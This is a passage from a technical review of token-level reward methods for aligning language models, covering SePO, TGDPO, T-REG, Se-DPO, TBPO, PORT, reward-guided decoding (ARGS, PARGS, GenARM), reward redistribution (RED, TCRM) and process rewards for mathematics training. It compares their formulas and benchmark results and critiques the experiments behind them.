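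It's doubtful that selecting tokens produces SePO's gains. Raising the share of selected tokens from 10% to 50% raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.4 to 14.8, but the score stayed around 14.7 at higher shares. Training on nearly all the tokens therefore worked about as well as training on the selected half. With every token included, SePO's loss is the same as SimPO's without the margin it requires between the two responses, so SePO's lead over SimPO may come from the missing margin or from other settings. Selection doesn't save much computation either, because the policy still has to process the whole response to predict the selected tokens.

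### How far the oracle's scores transfer

In the most extreme successful transfer, an oracle with 410 million parameters scored tokens to train a policy with 6.9 billion, 16.8 times as many. The policy scored 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above DPO's 12.8. A 1.4-billion-parameter oracle raised this to 14.8, but one with 70 million parameters gave only 5.7, hardly better than no training. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, which made it hard to distinguish the important ones. In all of these runs, the dataset's labels still determined which response was better, so the policy's training did not depend on the oracle alone.

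In the main experiments, the oracles trained on all 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs and then scored those same pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that a random sample should be enough to train an oracle. They prove that, on average, an oracle trained on a sample gives responses rewards no higher than an oracle trained on all the data. The proof assumes that the policies learned from different samples average out to the policy learned from all the data. It is also about the size of a response's total reward, whereas SePO needs the tokens to be ranked correctly by score.

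In practice, smaller samples did real damage. When the oracle had trained on less than 40% of the pairs, the TinyLLaMA policy ended up worse than before training. The threshold was 50% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 70% for the 13-billion one. These oracles had to score many pairs they had never seen, so this is the closest SePO comes to a test on new text, and the results deteriorated quickly even within one dataset. (An oracle with less training may also score familiar pairs badly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.)

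Another experiment trained the 13-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with weaker responses. DPO lowered the policy's Arena-Hard score from 12.0 to 10.6 and SimPO lowered it to 11.4, while SePO raised it to 13.6. By ignoring most tokens, SePO seems to protect a strong policy from bad data. Yang and colleagues call the data out-of-distribution, but by their description the oracle trains on such data, so it was out-of-distribution only for the policy.

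In all the experiments, the oracle and the policy came from the same model family and shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Yang and colleagues say this significantly limits SePO's practical use. A score for the token "guise" can't be used to train a policy whose tokenizer treats "disguise" as one token, unless someone maps one vocabulary onto the other. xCOMET avoided this problem in translation by scoring words.

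In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested SePO on newer models as a baseline for their own method. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SePO scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (48.5 against 47.0) but lower on Arena-Hard (33.1 against 35.9). With Gemma-2-9B, SePO produced degenerate text despite extensive tuning, while DPO worked well. They were testing a competitor's method, but the results suggest that SePO's advantage doesn't extend reliably to other model families.

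### Varying β from token to token

SePO either keeps a token or ignores it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, keep all the tokens and vary their weights. In DPO, one constant β multiplies every token's log-ratio. TGDPO adjusts it according to a token score r̂ from an existing reward model:

loss = −log σ(sum of (1 + α r̂) × β log(π / π_ref) over the chosen tokens − sum of (1 − α r̂) × β log(π / π_ref) over the rejected tokens)

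With α at 0.5, a token with a score of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a chosen response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Good tokens therefore count for more in responses the policy should imitate than in those it should avoid. In principle, the scores could come from any token-level reward model, but Zhu and colleagues take them from a model already trained with DPO, so the developer has to train twice.

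With preference labels from PairRM, a response-level model, TGDPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score to 34.3, compared with 30.4 for DPO. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO's score dropped to 17.9 and SimPO's to 2.4, while TGDPO's stayed at 34.3.

The published settings make these gains hard to explain. For this model, α was 0.5 and the β used inside r̂ was 0.01. A token that DPO made 20 times as probable would have a score of 0.01 × log 20 ≈ 0.03 and, in a chosen response, a weight of 1.015. Most weights would be even closer to 1, which would make TGDPO almost identical to DPO with the same β. TGDPO used a β of 0.1 in its own loss, but ordinary DPO with that β scored only 26.7. The code may scale the scores differently from the formula, or something else in the set-up may explain the gains.

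Tiny weights would explain why the source of the scores hardly mattered in one test. The scores came from two DPO models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%, and the TGDPO policies trained with them had win rates of 42.8% and 43.9%. The source seemed to matter much more when training began from a Llama-3 model that had only had supervised training. The policy's win rate was then 12.8% with scores from a DPO model and 26.9% with scores from a SimPO model, but α and β also differed between the two runs.

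The derivation also has a gap. In DPO, the β log Z terms of the two responses cancel. When weights vary by token, each position has its own term, and these don't cancel once the responses diverge. Zhu and colleagues drop the leftover term because it doesn't depend on the policy, so it can't change which policy is best for a given pair. But one policy has to fit many pairs, and the leftover term changes how strongly each pair influences its training. The same argument would make SimPO's margin irrelevant, but Zhu and colleagues tuned that margin for each model.

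### Scores from two opposite prompts

T-REG doesn't need a model trained to score tokens. It takes the reference model and gives it two prompts, each containing the response to be scored. One asks for a rewrite that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for a worse one. The model doesn't actually write anything. Instead, it computes how probable each token of the original response would be as part of the rewrite. If a token has probability a under the first prompt and b under the second,

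token score = σ(log(a / b)) − 0.5 = a / (a + b) − 0.5

If "Sydney" has probability 0.1 in a better answer and 0.4 in a worse one, its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) − 0.5 = −0.3. Scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and scoring a whole response takes two passes through the model. Because both prompts contain the complete response, a token's score can depend on words that come after it, which is harmless when the responses are already stored.

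The scores enter the loss as a regulariser, an extra term that nudges the policy without replacing its main objective:

loss = DPO loss − α × w × (sum of β × token score × log π over the tokens of both responses)

The extra term makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. The weight w is σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen one). It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to favour the chosen response, so the token scores have the most influence on pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

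With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, T-REG raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 47.0 to 50.8 and the Arena-Hard score from 35.9 to 40.3. With Gemma-2-9B the gains were smaller, from 68.9 to 70.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 58.6 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard. Fixing w at a constant removed most of Llama's AlpacaEval 2 gain (48.0) and all of its Arena-Hard gain (35.1).

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the prompted scores with scores from a DPO model and kept the rest of the method the same. AlpacaEval 2 fell only to 49.8, but Arena-Hard fell to 36.9, barely above DPO. Token scores from a general model that can tell better text from worse were therefore at least as useful as scores from a model trained on the preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for token rewards, so they couldn't measure how accurate either set of scores was and gave three examples instead. In one, the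 user wants only the first letter of "Test" capitalised, but the response is all capitals. The T-REG policy assigns the mistake a negative implicit reward, while the DPO policy assigns it a positive one.

### Whether the scores go out of date

SePO, TGDPO and T-REG use token scores that stay fixed while the policy trains. Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during DPO training, and they argue that any fixed score becomes stale. Their method, Se-DPO, recomputes the scores at each step from the policy itself. It multiplies every token's implicit reward in the DPO loss by a credit c, which averages 1 within each response.

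The credit formula starts from a statistical argument. If the noise in different tokens' rewards is independent, the credits that give the least noisy comparison between two responses are

c ∝ (size of the token's true reward) / (variance of its noise)

Both quantities are unknown, so Zhao and colleagues use the size of the implicit reward as a proxy for the first and the entropy of the reference model's next-token prediction as a proxy for the second. A network with 16 hidden units learns to turn these two numbers into a credit while the policy trains. The extra work lengthened training by 6.85%.

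In a separate run with LoRA, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were also in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This overlap is lower than the 56% measured for implicit rewards under ordinary DPO, probably in part because the credit network had only begun to learn. It is also weak evidence about SePO and TGDPO, which take their scores from a DPO model that has finished training.

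The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' comparison with frozen credit, because they froze it after a warm-up of only about 4% of training. TGDPO is a better test of fixed but mature scores. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not corrected for length. Two response-level models labelled the pairs.

| Training method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels |
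|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7 / 30.4 | 40.8 / 36.2 |
| Credit frozen after warm-up | 42.3 / 31.2 | 41.2 / 38.3 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 / 34.3 | 42.5 / 40.5 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2 / 42.6 | 50.6 / 43.3 |

With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still had a clear lead after correction for length (47.4 against 38.2). On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where Se-DPO trained only LoRA adapters, it beat TGDPO on Arena-Hard (28.8 against 25.4) but scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (34.2 against 35.8). Se-DPO and TGDPO also use different formulas, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of updating the scores.

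Token scores can go out of date here for a different reason than in PGG-RM, which needed retraining because the policy was writing new kinds of text. The stored pairs here don't change, so a correct score stays correct if it measures how much people like the token in its context. But a score that measures how much the policy still has to learn from the token goes out of date as the policy learns, and Se-DPO's credit may partly measure this.

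SePO, TGDPO and Se-DPO handle tokens with a strongly negative implicit reward in a chosen response differently. SePO would leave such a token out and TGDPO would reduce its weight, since both treat it as a bad token in a good answer. Se-DPO uses only the magnitude of the reward, so it tends to raise the weight and push the token's probability up harder. All three methods beat DPO in their own experiments, but they can't all be right about these tokens, so the benchmark gains are weak evidence that any of them assigns credit correctly.

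Another weakness of the credit network is that it learns by reducing the preference loss, which rewards it for emphasising tokens that already separate the two responses, whether or not those tokens caused the preference. Like SePO, Se-DPO may be weaker on tasks that require precision. With PairRM labels, it scored 9.6 for writing on MT-Bench but only 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics, and its overall score was below DPO's (7.4 against 8.0).

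### Comparing the responses token by token

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that token-level versions of DPO still fit a preference model of whole responses and only distribute its signal differently across tokens, and that nothing in the loss requires the policy to make a good choice at each point in the text. They criticise TDPO, which penalises drift at each token, and TIS-DPO, which weights tokens using two contrasting models. SePO, TGDPO, Se-DPO and the DPO part of T-REG also reduce each response to one number before comparing responses.

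In the Canberra example, DPO could fit the pair without separating the two city names. Reweighting the tokens doesn't rule this out, because the comparison still depends only on the weighted totals.

Their alternative, TBPO, applies the Bradley–Terry formula at every position. It compares the first token of the chosen response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, until the shorter response ends. In its simplest form the loss is

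loss = average over positions t of −log σ(r̂(chosen token t) − r̂(rejected token t) − β log w_t)

where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. At the third position, "Canberra" now competes directly with "Sydney", and the policy can reduce that part of the loss only by separating the two names. The words "It is" have no effect, because they are the same in both responses.

The correction w_t is necessary because the two tokens usually follow different text. If the chosen response is already in a better position, its next token shouldn't get credit for that. One version of TBPO trains a small extra output layer to estimate the correction, and the other calculates it from how far the policy has moved from the reference model in each context. The experiments also used a more flexible loss than the logistic one, with a setting for how much weight to give uncertain comparisons.

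Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model, minimising the loss gives the best policy at every position, where each token is judged as if the reference model will write the rest. The proof takes preferences between individual tokens as given, but the data contain only preferences between whole responses. TBPO therefore assumes that the chosen response tends to be ahead at every position, so the way it assigns credit to tokens comes from this assumption rather than from new information.

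TBPO compares tokens at the same position in two responses, which suits responses with parallel wording. But if one answer begins "Canberra is the capital" and the other "It is Sydney", it compares "Canberra" with "It" and "the" with "Sydney". Nguyen and colleagues reply that the comparisons take the preceding text into account and that the correction prevents the whole preference from being assigned to any one token. Neither point makes the comparison between "the" and "Sydney" meaningful.

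On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3-8B averaged 70.5 with the better version of TBPO, 67.9 with TDPO and 66.2 with DPO. On GSM8K, it scored 79.2 with TBPO and 74.2 with DPO. TBPO also had the best length-corrected win rates on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, with shorter answers than the other methods. These results make it look unlikely that token-level training generally harms reasoning. The main experiments don't compare TBPO with SePO, TGDPO, T-REG or Se-DPO.

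### Token weights against wrong labels

Token weights may also help when a pair is mislabelled. Ding Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a separate team from TGDPO's, observe in *PORT* that such a pair still contains many harmless tokens. PORT uses the policy's own probabilities to judge where the label looks suspicious, and gives those positions less weight.

At each step, PORT ranks all the tokens in the current batch by the probability the policy gives them. Like TBPO, it pairs the responses position by position:

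weight = γ × exp(−ρ × (rank of the rejected token − rank of the chosen token))

Ranks run from 0 to 1, and the experiments used γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3. If the rejected token ranks at 0.9 and the chosen one at 0.2, the weight is 1.5 × exp(−0.21) ≈ 1.22. Swapping the ranks gives about 1.85. The largest possible weight is only 1.8 times the smallest, so PORT gives every position some weight.

According to the theory behind the formula, a token should count for less when its label is likely to be wrong and when it would change the model a lot. Calculating this exactly would take a lot of compute and require knowing which labels are wrong, so the formula uses the difference in rank as a substitute. Across 8,752 tokens, this difference had a correlation of 0.45 with a measure of the ideal quantity, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

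In the main tests, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, and both LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With 30% of AlpacaFarm's labels flipped, LLaMA-2-7B's win rate was 67.6% with PORT, 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with SamS, which selects training samples. With Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS were level. On HH-RLHF, PORT's lead over DPO grew as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, with the share of safe responses falling from 0.56 to 0.53 with PORT and from 0.45 to 0.38 with DPO.

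Preference training is meant to correct a policy that prefers the wrong response, but PORT gives such corrections less weight. This is sensible when the policy is more reliable than the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem in their theory, where the guarantee for randomly flipped labels fails at the start of training and holds only once the policy separates most correctly labelled pairs. In their main comparisons, all the rival methods work on whole responses or whole pairs, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on weighting individual tokens.

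### Separate scorers and specialised scorers

The methods differ in how much they still rely on a reward model for tokens.

| Method | Source of the token scores or weights | Changes during training? | Needs another model trained on preferences to score tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SePO | Small DPO model | No | Yes |
| TGDPO | Earlier DPO model | No | Yes |
| T-REG | Reference model with two prompts | No | No |
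| Se-DPO | Policy's implicit reward and a tiny network | Yes | No |
| TBPO | Policy's implicit reward, corrected for context | Yes | No |
| PORT | Ranks of the policy's token probabilities | Yes | No |

Se-DPO and TBPO use the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate token-level reward model, so the policy itself acts as the specialised reward model. Any weakness of implicit rewards on unfamiliar wording could therefore remain, though training on stored pairs exposes it less than scoring new text would.

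T-REG and PORT go further, since neither trains anything to score tokens. PORT's weights indicate how far to trust a comparison, not which tokens are good, so they aren't rewards. T-REG produces token rewards, and its prompts could in principle score text on any subject without retraining. However, Zhou and colleagues used them only on chat data, and they relied on a response-level reward model, ArmoRM, to decide which response in each pair was better.

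## Scoring responses that are not yet finished

Methods that learn from stored preference pairs always have the whole response, but steering a model while it is still writing requires a score for the prefix, the part of the response written so far. An ordinary response-level reward model seems able to provide this score without further training. Developers normally apply its output layer to the representation at the last token, but they can just as easily apply it to an earlier one.

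*ARGS* (2024) uses such scores to choose the next token. The language model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change, and the reward model adjusts its choices as it writes. If the next token is sampled, the rule is

P(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(w × R(text so far + token))

where w sets the strength of the guidance. The other use is in reinforcement learning, where the change in score from one prefix to the next can serve as a token reward. The table gives made-up prefix scores for the Canberra example.

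| Text so far | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.3 | – |
| It | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| It is | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| It is Canberra | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| It is Canberra. | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| It is Sydney | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| It is Sydney. | 0.2 | +0.1 |

Both uses work well in this example. If the frozen model would write "Canberra" 60% of the time and w is 1, guidance raises this to 79%. When the changes are used as token rewards, "Canberra" receives +0.6 and "Sydney" receives −0.3.

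If we swap the scores of "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney" and leave the others unchanged, the reward model still ranks the complete responses correctly, but guidance lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 38%. Reinforcement learning can recover from this, because the full stop after "Canberra" now receives a reward of +1.1, which offsets the low score before it. Guided generation chooses the city before it scores the full stop, so the later reward can't correct the choice.

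### Why the prefix scores can be wrong

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give any score to a prefix, for the same reason that token rewards are undetermined. In an extreme case, every prefix scores zero, so the frozen model writes exactly as it would without guidance until the last token.

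The theorem describes what the loss permits. A real network might still give sensible scores to prefixes, since it uses the same weights for them as for complete responses. Rashid and colleagues tested this by asking two people which of two unfinished summaries looked more promising. The reward model's scores matched their choices for 80% of pairs of complete summaries, but for only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. There were only about ten pairs at each length.

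Larger tests have had similar results. *TreeBoN* (2024) finds that, for responses longer than 128 tokens, a reward model's score for the first third correlates little with its score for the whole, even when the cut falls at the end of a complete thought. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven language models and had them rank pairs of responses by their first halves. Five of the seven were between 48% and 53% accurate, which is about chance, and the two largest reached 60%. On complete responses, all seven were between 84% and 94% accurate.

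### Training on unfinished responses

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to cut both responses in a pair after the same number of tokens and train on the prefixes too:

loss at length i = −log σ(R(first i tokens of chosen) − R(first i tokens of rejected))

Nobody has judged the prefixes, so each inherits the label of its complete response. These labels substitute for real judgments of prefixes, which in theory would determine the token rewards. An excellent opening sentence is labelled bad whenever the response goes wrong later, but over many pairs such errors partly cancel. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning response. A prefix score therefore measures how promising a prefix is, given how responses in the dataset usually continue.

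Sampling with these scores still doesn't reproduce the policy that RLHF aims for. That policy weights each token by the average of exp(w × R) over every way the reference model might finish the response, and there are far too many of these to add up. Suppose one token always leads to a final reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have the same average reward, but with w = 1 their weights are 2.7 and 4.2. The second token gets more weight because later choices can steer towards the reward of 2.

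Rashid and colleagues prove that their sampling rule is proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies, one for texts of i tokens and the other for texts of i − 1 tokens. Each is the best policy for its own length, but they don't combine into a single policy for whole responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the rule needs little enough computation to be practical.

The method, called PARGS, was tested with frozen models of up to 7 billion parameters. A separate response-level reward model scored the results, and the table shows the average scores over 100 samples.

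| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, most probable token | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best of ten responses | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, so the third row is the fair comparison. Training on prefixes helps clearly on summaries and slightly on UltraFeedback, but not on dialogue. The pattern is similar in GPT-4's comparisons, where PARGS with sampling beat ARGS on 73% of summaries, but only by 49% to 40% on dialogue and 42% to 35% on UltraFeedback.

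ARGS also beats ordinary sampling in all three columns, so its prefix scores can't have been pure noise, though some of the gain may come from always taking the top token. Many prefixes of a short summary could pass for complete summaries, which would make them easier to score. On English–German translation, by contrast, ARGS lowered the BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) from 31.7 to 29.4, while PARGS raised it to 33.2. The uncertainty in each figure is about 3.5 points, so this test is weak evidence.

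Guidance also adds computation, because the reward model has to score ten candidates for every token written. The increase was 47% with a reward model about one twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter language model. Writing ten responses and keeping the best adds 900%, but this method did much better than guidance on two of the three tasks.

### A small reward model guiding a large one

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid scoring candidates one by one. Their reward model is itself a language model, and the reward of a response is the log-probability it gives to that response:

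R(response) = sum of log π_r(token) over the response

Here π_r is the reward model's probability for a token, given the text before it. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on ordinary preference pairs. The reward resembles DPO's implicit reward without the reference model, so no particular policy is built into the training. To generate text, the frozen model's probabilities are multiplied by the reward model's:

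P(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_r(token)^(1/β)

If the frozen model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40%, the reward model gives them 80% and 20%, and β is 1, the products are 0.48 and 0.08. Normalised, these give "Canberra" a probability of 86%. One pass through each model gives the probabilities for every possible next token. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, compared with 131 seconds for Transfer-Q, which writes out a continuation for each candidate before scoring it.

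Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can express any preference over complete responses, so it is as expressive as an ordinary reward model. But that result concerns the probabilities of whole responses, while the sampling rule normalises probabilities at each token separately. This does not account for how much better or worse the possible continuations are, so the rule only approximates the policy in the theorem.

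The main test used one 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, to guide frozen Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, with the smallest Tulu 2 model's answers as the reference, guidance did better than DPO training at 7 billion parameters and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training. With GPT-4's answers as the reference, it recovered about 60% with length correction and 50% without.

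So a small token-level reward model can guide a frozen model ten times its size. This is also a real test of a trained scorer, because the same reward model worked with all three language models. However, these models belong to one family, and the method needs a shared vocabulary because it multiplies probabilities token by token. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, guiding the large model with the implicit reward of a small DPO model.

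In this test, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual guidance strength of 1.5. Xu and colleagues lowered the strength to 0.4, but ARGS still did poorly on long answers. This fits the evidence that an ordinary reward model's scores are least reliable far from the end of a response.

GenARM may have trouble with unfamiliar wording, because its score depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens. Razin and colleagues found that removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't fix this weakness. Xu and colleagues tested GenARM only on general preferences, helpfulness and harmlessness, and left mathematics and code to later work. To handle several goals at once, GenARM uses one reward model per goal and combines them by multiplication. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) replace these with a single reward model that adjusts to the balance of goals a user wants.

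### Dividing up a score after the fact

In reinforcement learning the response is finished before any training happens, so a reward model can score it as usual and the developer only has to divide up the result. The method in *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, called RED, uses the change in prefix score:

reward of token t = R(first t tokens) − R(first t − 1 tokens)

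The rewards add up to R(response) − R(prompt). This is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same whatever the prefix scores are, even with the swapped Canberra scores.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the reward for any particular token makes sense. In one of the paper's illustrations, the answer "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" scores 0.80, and RED gives 0.40 of that 0.80 to "Yes". This looks reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how often the division is right.

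Chan and colleagues' attention-based method has a different weakness. Its token rewards add up to the right total, but attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. If a good answer contains one wrong date and the reward model gives that date a high attention weight, the date gets a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff according to what each part contributes.

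Training with RED often improved policies. On questions from the Nectar dataset, GPT-4 preferred a LLaMA-7B policy trained with RED to the supervised model in 59.5% of comparisons and preferred the supervised model in 20.5%. The corresponding figures were 33.5% and 31.5% for ordinary PPO, and 28.5% and 31.5% for the attention method. People choosing among three responses also picked RED's most often on all three datasets tested.

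With Llama-3-8B, the advantage almost disappears. On Nectar, RED won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, while PPO won 38% and lost 25.5%, so RED's margin was only half a point larger. On Reddit summaries it did slightly worse than PPO. (The paper also reports identical reward scores for its Llama-3 policies on both tasks, which must be a mistake, so GPT-4's verdicts are the safer guide.)

RED may help even if its individual token rewards are inaccurate. Chan and colleagues included a control that divides the score equally among all the tokens, which adds no information about which ones matter. In their dialogue experiment, the average reward during training was 5.78 when the whole score was given at the end, 6.44 when it was divided equally and 6.55 when it was divided by attention weights. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading the reward across the response. In a smaller experiment on writing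 positive film reviews, attention weights did much better than equal shares (8.32 against 6.60), so it can also matter which tokens get more of the reward. RED's experiments did not include an equal-shares control.

### Making each prefix score a forecast

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), gives prefix scores a definite meaning. The score at any point should be the average final score of the responses that could follow:

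R(prefix) = average of R(complete response), given the prefix

Each score should therefore equal the average of the scores one token later. Suppose again that "It is" continues with "Canberra" 60% of the time, and that the complete responses score 1.2 and 0.2. The score after "It is" should then be 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8. It rises by 0.4 if the next word is "Canberra" and falls by 0.6 if it is "Sydney". These changes are the advantages of the two words, so in this ideal case the score changes that RED uses would give each token the right credit.

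Training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, for both the chosen and the rejected response:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.1 × sum of (R(prefix) − R(next prefix))² + 0.01 × sum of (R(prefix) − R(complete response))²

The first penalty discourages sudden jumps in the score, and the second pulls each score towards the final one. Both treat the later score as a fixed target, so training moves the forecast towards the outcome and not the reverse. These are two standard ways to train a value function, hence the paper's title. The method needs no extra labels and no change to the network. But the penalties need small weights. In a test with only the second penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on complete responses from 92.7% to 72.8%.

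The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, first for complete responses and then for their first halves.

| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward (DPO) | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
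| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

TCRM greatly improves the ranking of half-finished responses and barely worsens the ranking of complete ones. The implicit reward also ranks half-finished responses well without special training, and it is clearly the best method with the smallest model. On RewardBench 2, which tests complete responses, TCRM scored higher than the ordinary reward model with Llama 3.1 8B (68.1 against 67.3) and Qwen3 32B (74.4 against 73.4), but lower with Qwen3 14B (71.1 against 72.2).

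Nikulkov also tested models on datasets they were not trained on. A TCRM trained on Skywork ranked 58.0% of half-finished HH-RLHF pairs correctly, compared with 66.1% for one trained on HH-RLHF. For complete responses, the figures were 62.6% and 72.5%. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered accuracy by similar amounts for half-finished responses (8.1 points) and complete ones (9.9 points).

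Moving to a new task was much harder. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A TCRM trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the implicit reward's 43.2. The TCRM trained on Skywork scored 23.7. The best reward model trained with labels on individual steps scored 78.3.

In PPO, TCRM replaced the extra network that estimates the value of each state. With a small trainable adapter added, the final policy was about as good as one from ordinary PPO, winning 33.7% of comparisons and losing 34.3%. A fully frozen TCRM cut peak memory use by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar scores during training. Better prefix scores thus made training more efficient but did not improve the policy. The frozen version's results also suggest that its forecasts remained useful as the policy changed,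 although they are based on how responses in the training data continue.

Early in a response, the model's forecasts are too low for responses that people went on to choose and too high for those they rejected. Some of this error is unavoidable because the outcome can't be known in advance. But the remaining errors also correlate with the scores, so the model isn't using all the information in the prefix.

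### How much the first half gives away

If a model ranks half-finished responses with 88.9% accuracy, most of the information needed for the ranking must be in the first half. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They kept only the beginning of every response in three preference datasets, trained reward models on the truncated responses and tested them on RewardBench.

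| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Training on half of each response worked about as well overall as training on the full response, and on RLHFlow it worked better. The effect varied widely by category, however. With Skywork responses cut to 50%, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.7% on reasoning but fell from 80.7% to 73.2% on ordinary chat. Halving the responses also made little difference to DPO. A Llama 3.1 8B policy scored 24.9 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on full responses and 25.2 after training on first halves. After training on first quarters it scored 21.1, slightly below its score of 21.5 before DPO.

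Qi and colleagues also found that a DPO model differs most from its reference model in the first tokens of a response. Using the DPO model for only the beginning and the reference model for the rest gave more reward, for the same drift from the reference model, than blending the two models throughout.

The opening of a response can predict which response people prefer even if they judge the whole. It usually gives the answer, refuses the request or sets the tone, and a writer who starts well tends to continue well. Cutting each response to the same fraction also leaves the longer one longer, so any preference for length still applies. Qi and colleagues warn that training on beginnings may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

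The finding helps to justify giving an unfinished response the label of the finished one, since the better response is often recognisable halfway through. It also makes accuracy on first halves a weaker test than it seems. A scorer could do well by giving a high score to a promising style in the first few sentences and then hardly changing that score, even when a wrong date appears near the end.

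## Token rewards in mathematics training at equal cost

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether a model's final answer is right, so training needs no preference pairs and no reward model to judge whole responses. Credit assignment is still a problem, because the check doesn't show which step of a wrong solution caused the error. Researchers have therefore adapted token and step rewards from preference training, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did when they trained Q-RM on checked solutions. But such rewards require generated text, extra models or computing time, and a developer could use the same resources for more training with answer checks alone.

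### One verdict for every token

GRPO has the policy write a group of solutions to each problem. A solution gets a reward R of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and all its tokens get the same advantage:

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Tokens in the right solutions get an advantage of +1.73, and tokens in the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

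Process rewards, also called dense rewards, add a second term that varies within a solution. A good step in a wrong solution can then receive a smaller penalty than the step that made the solution wrong.

### Process rewards from right and wrong answers

Labels for individual steps are expensive, so Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, learn from the correctness of the answer alone. Their reward model has the implicit form familiar from DPO:

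r(token) = β × log(π_r(token) / π_ref(token)), and R = the sum of r over the solution

Here π_r is the model that they train as a reward model. They don't need pairs, because the loss can fit σ(R) to a label y for each solution, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

loss = −y × log σ(R) − (1 − y) × log(1 − σ(R))

A solution with R = 2 has a loss of 0.13 if it is right and 2.13 if it is wrong.

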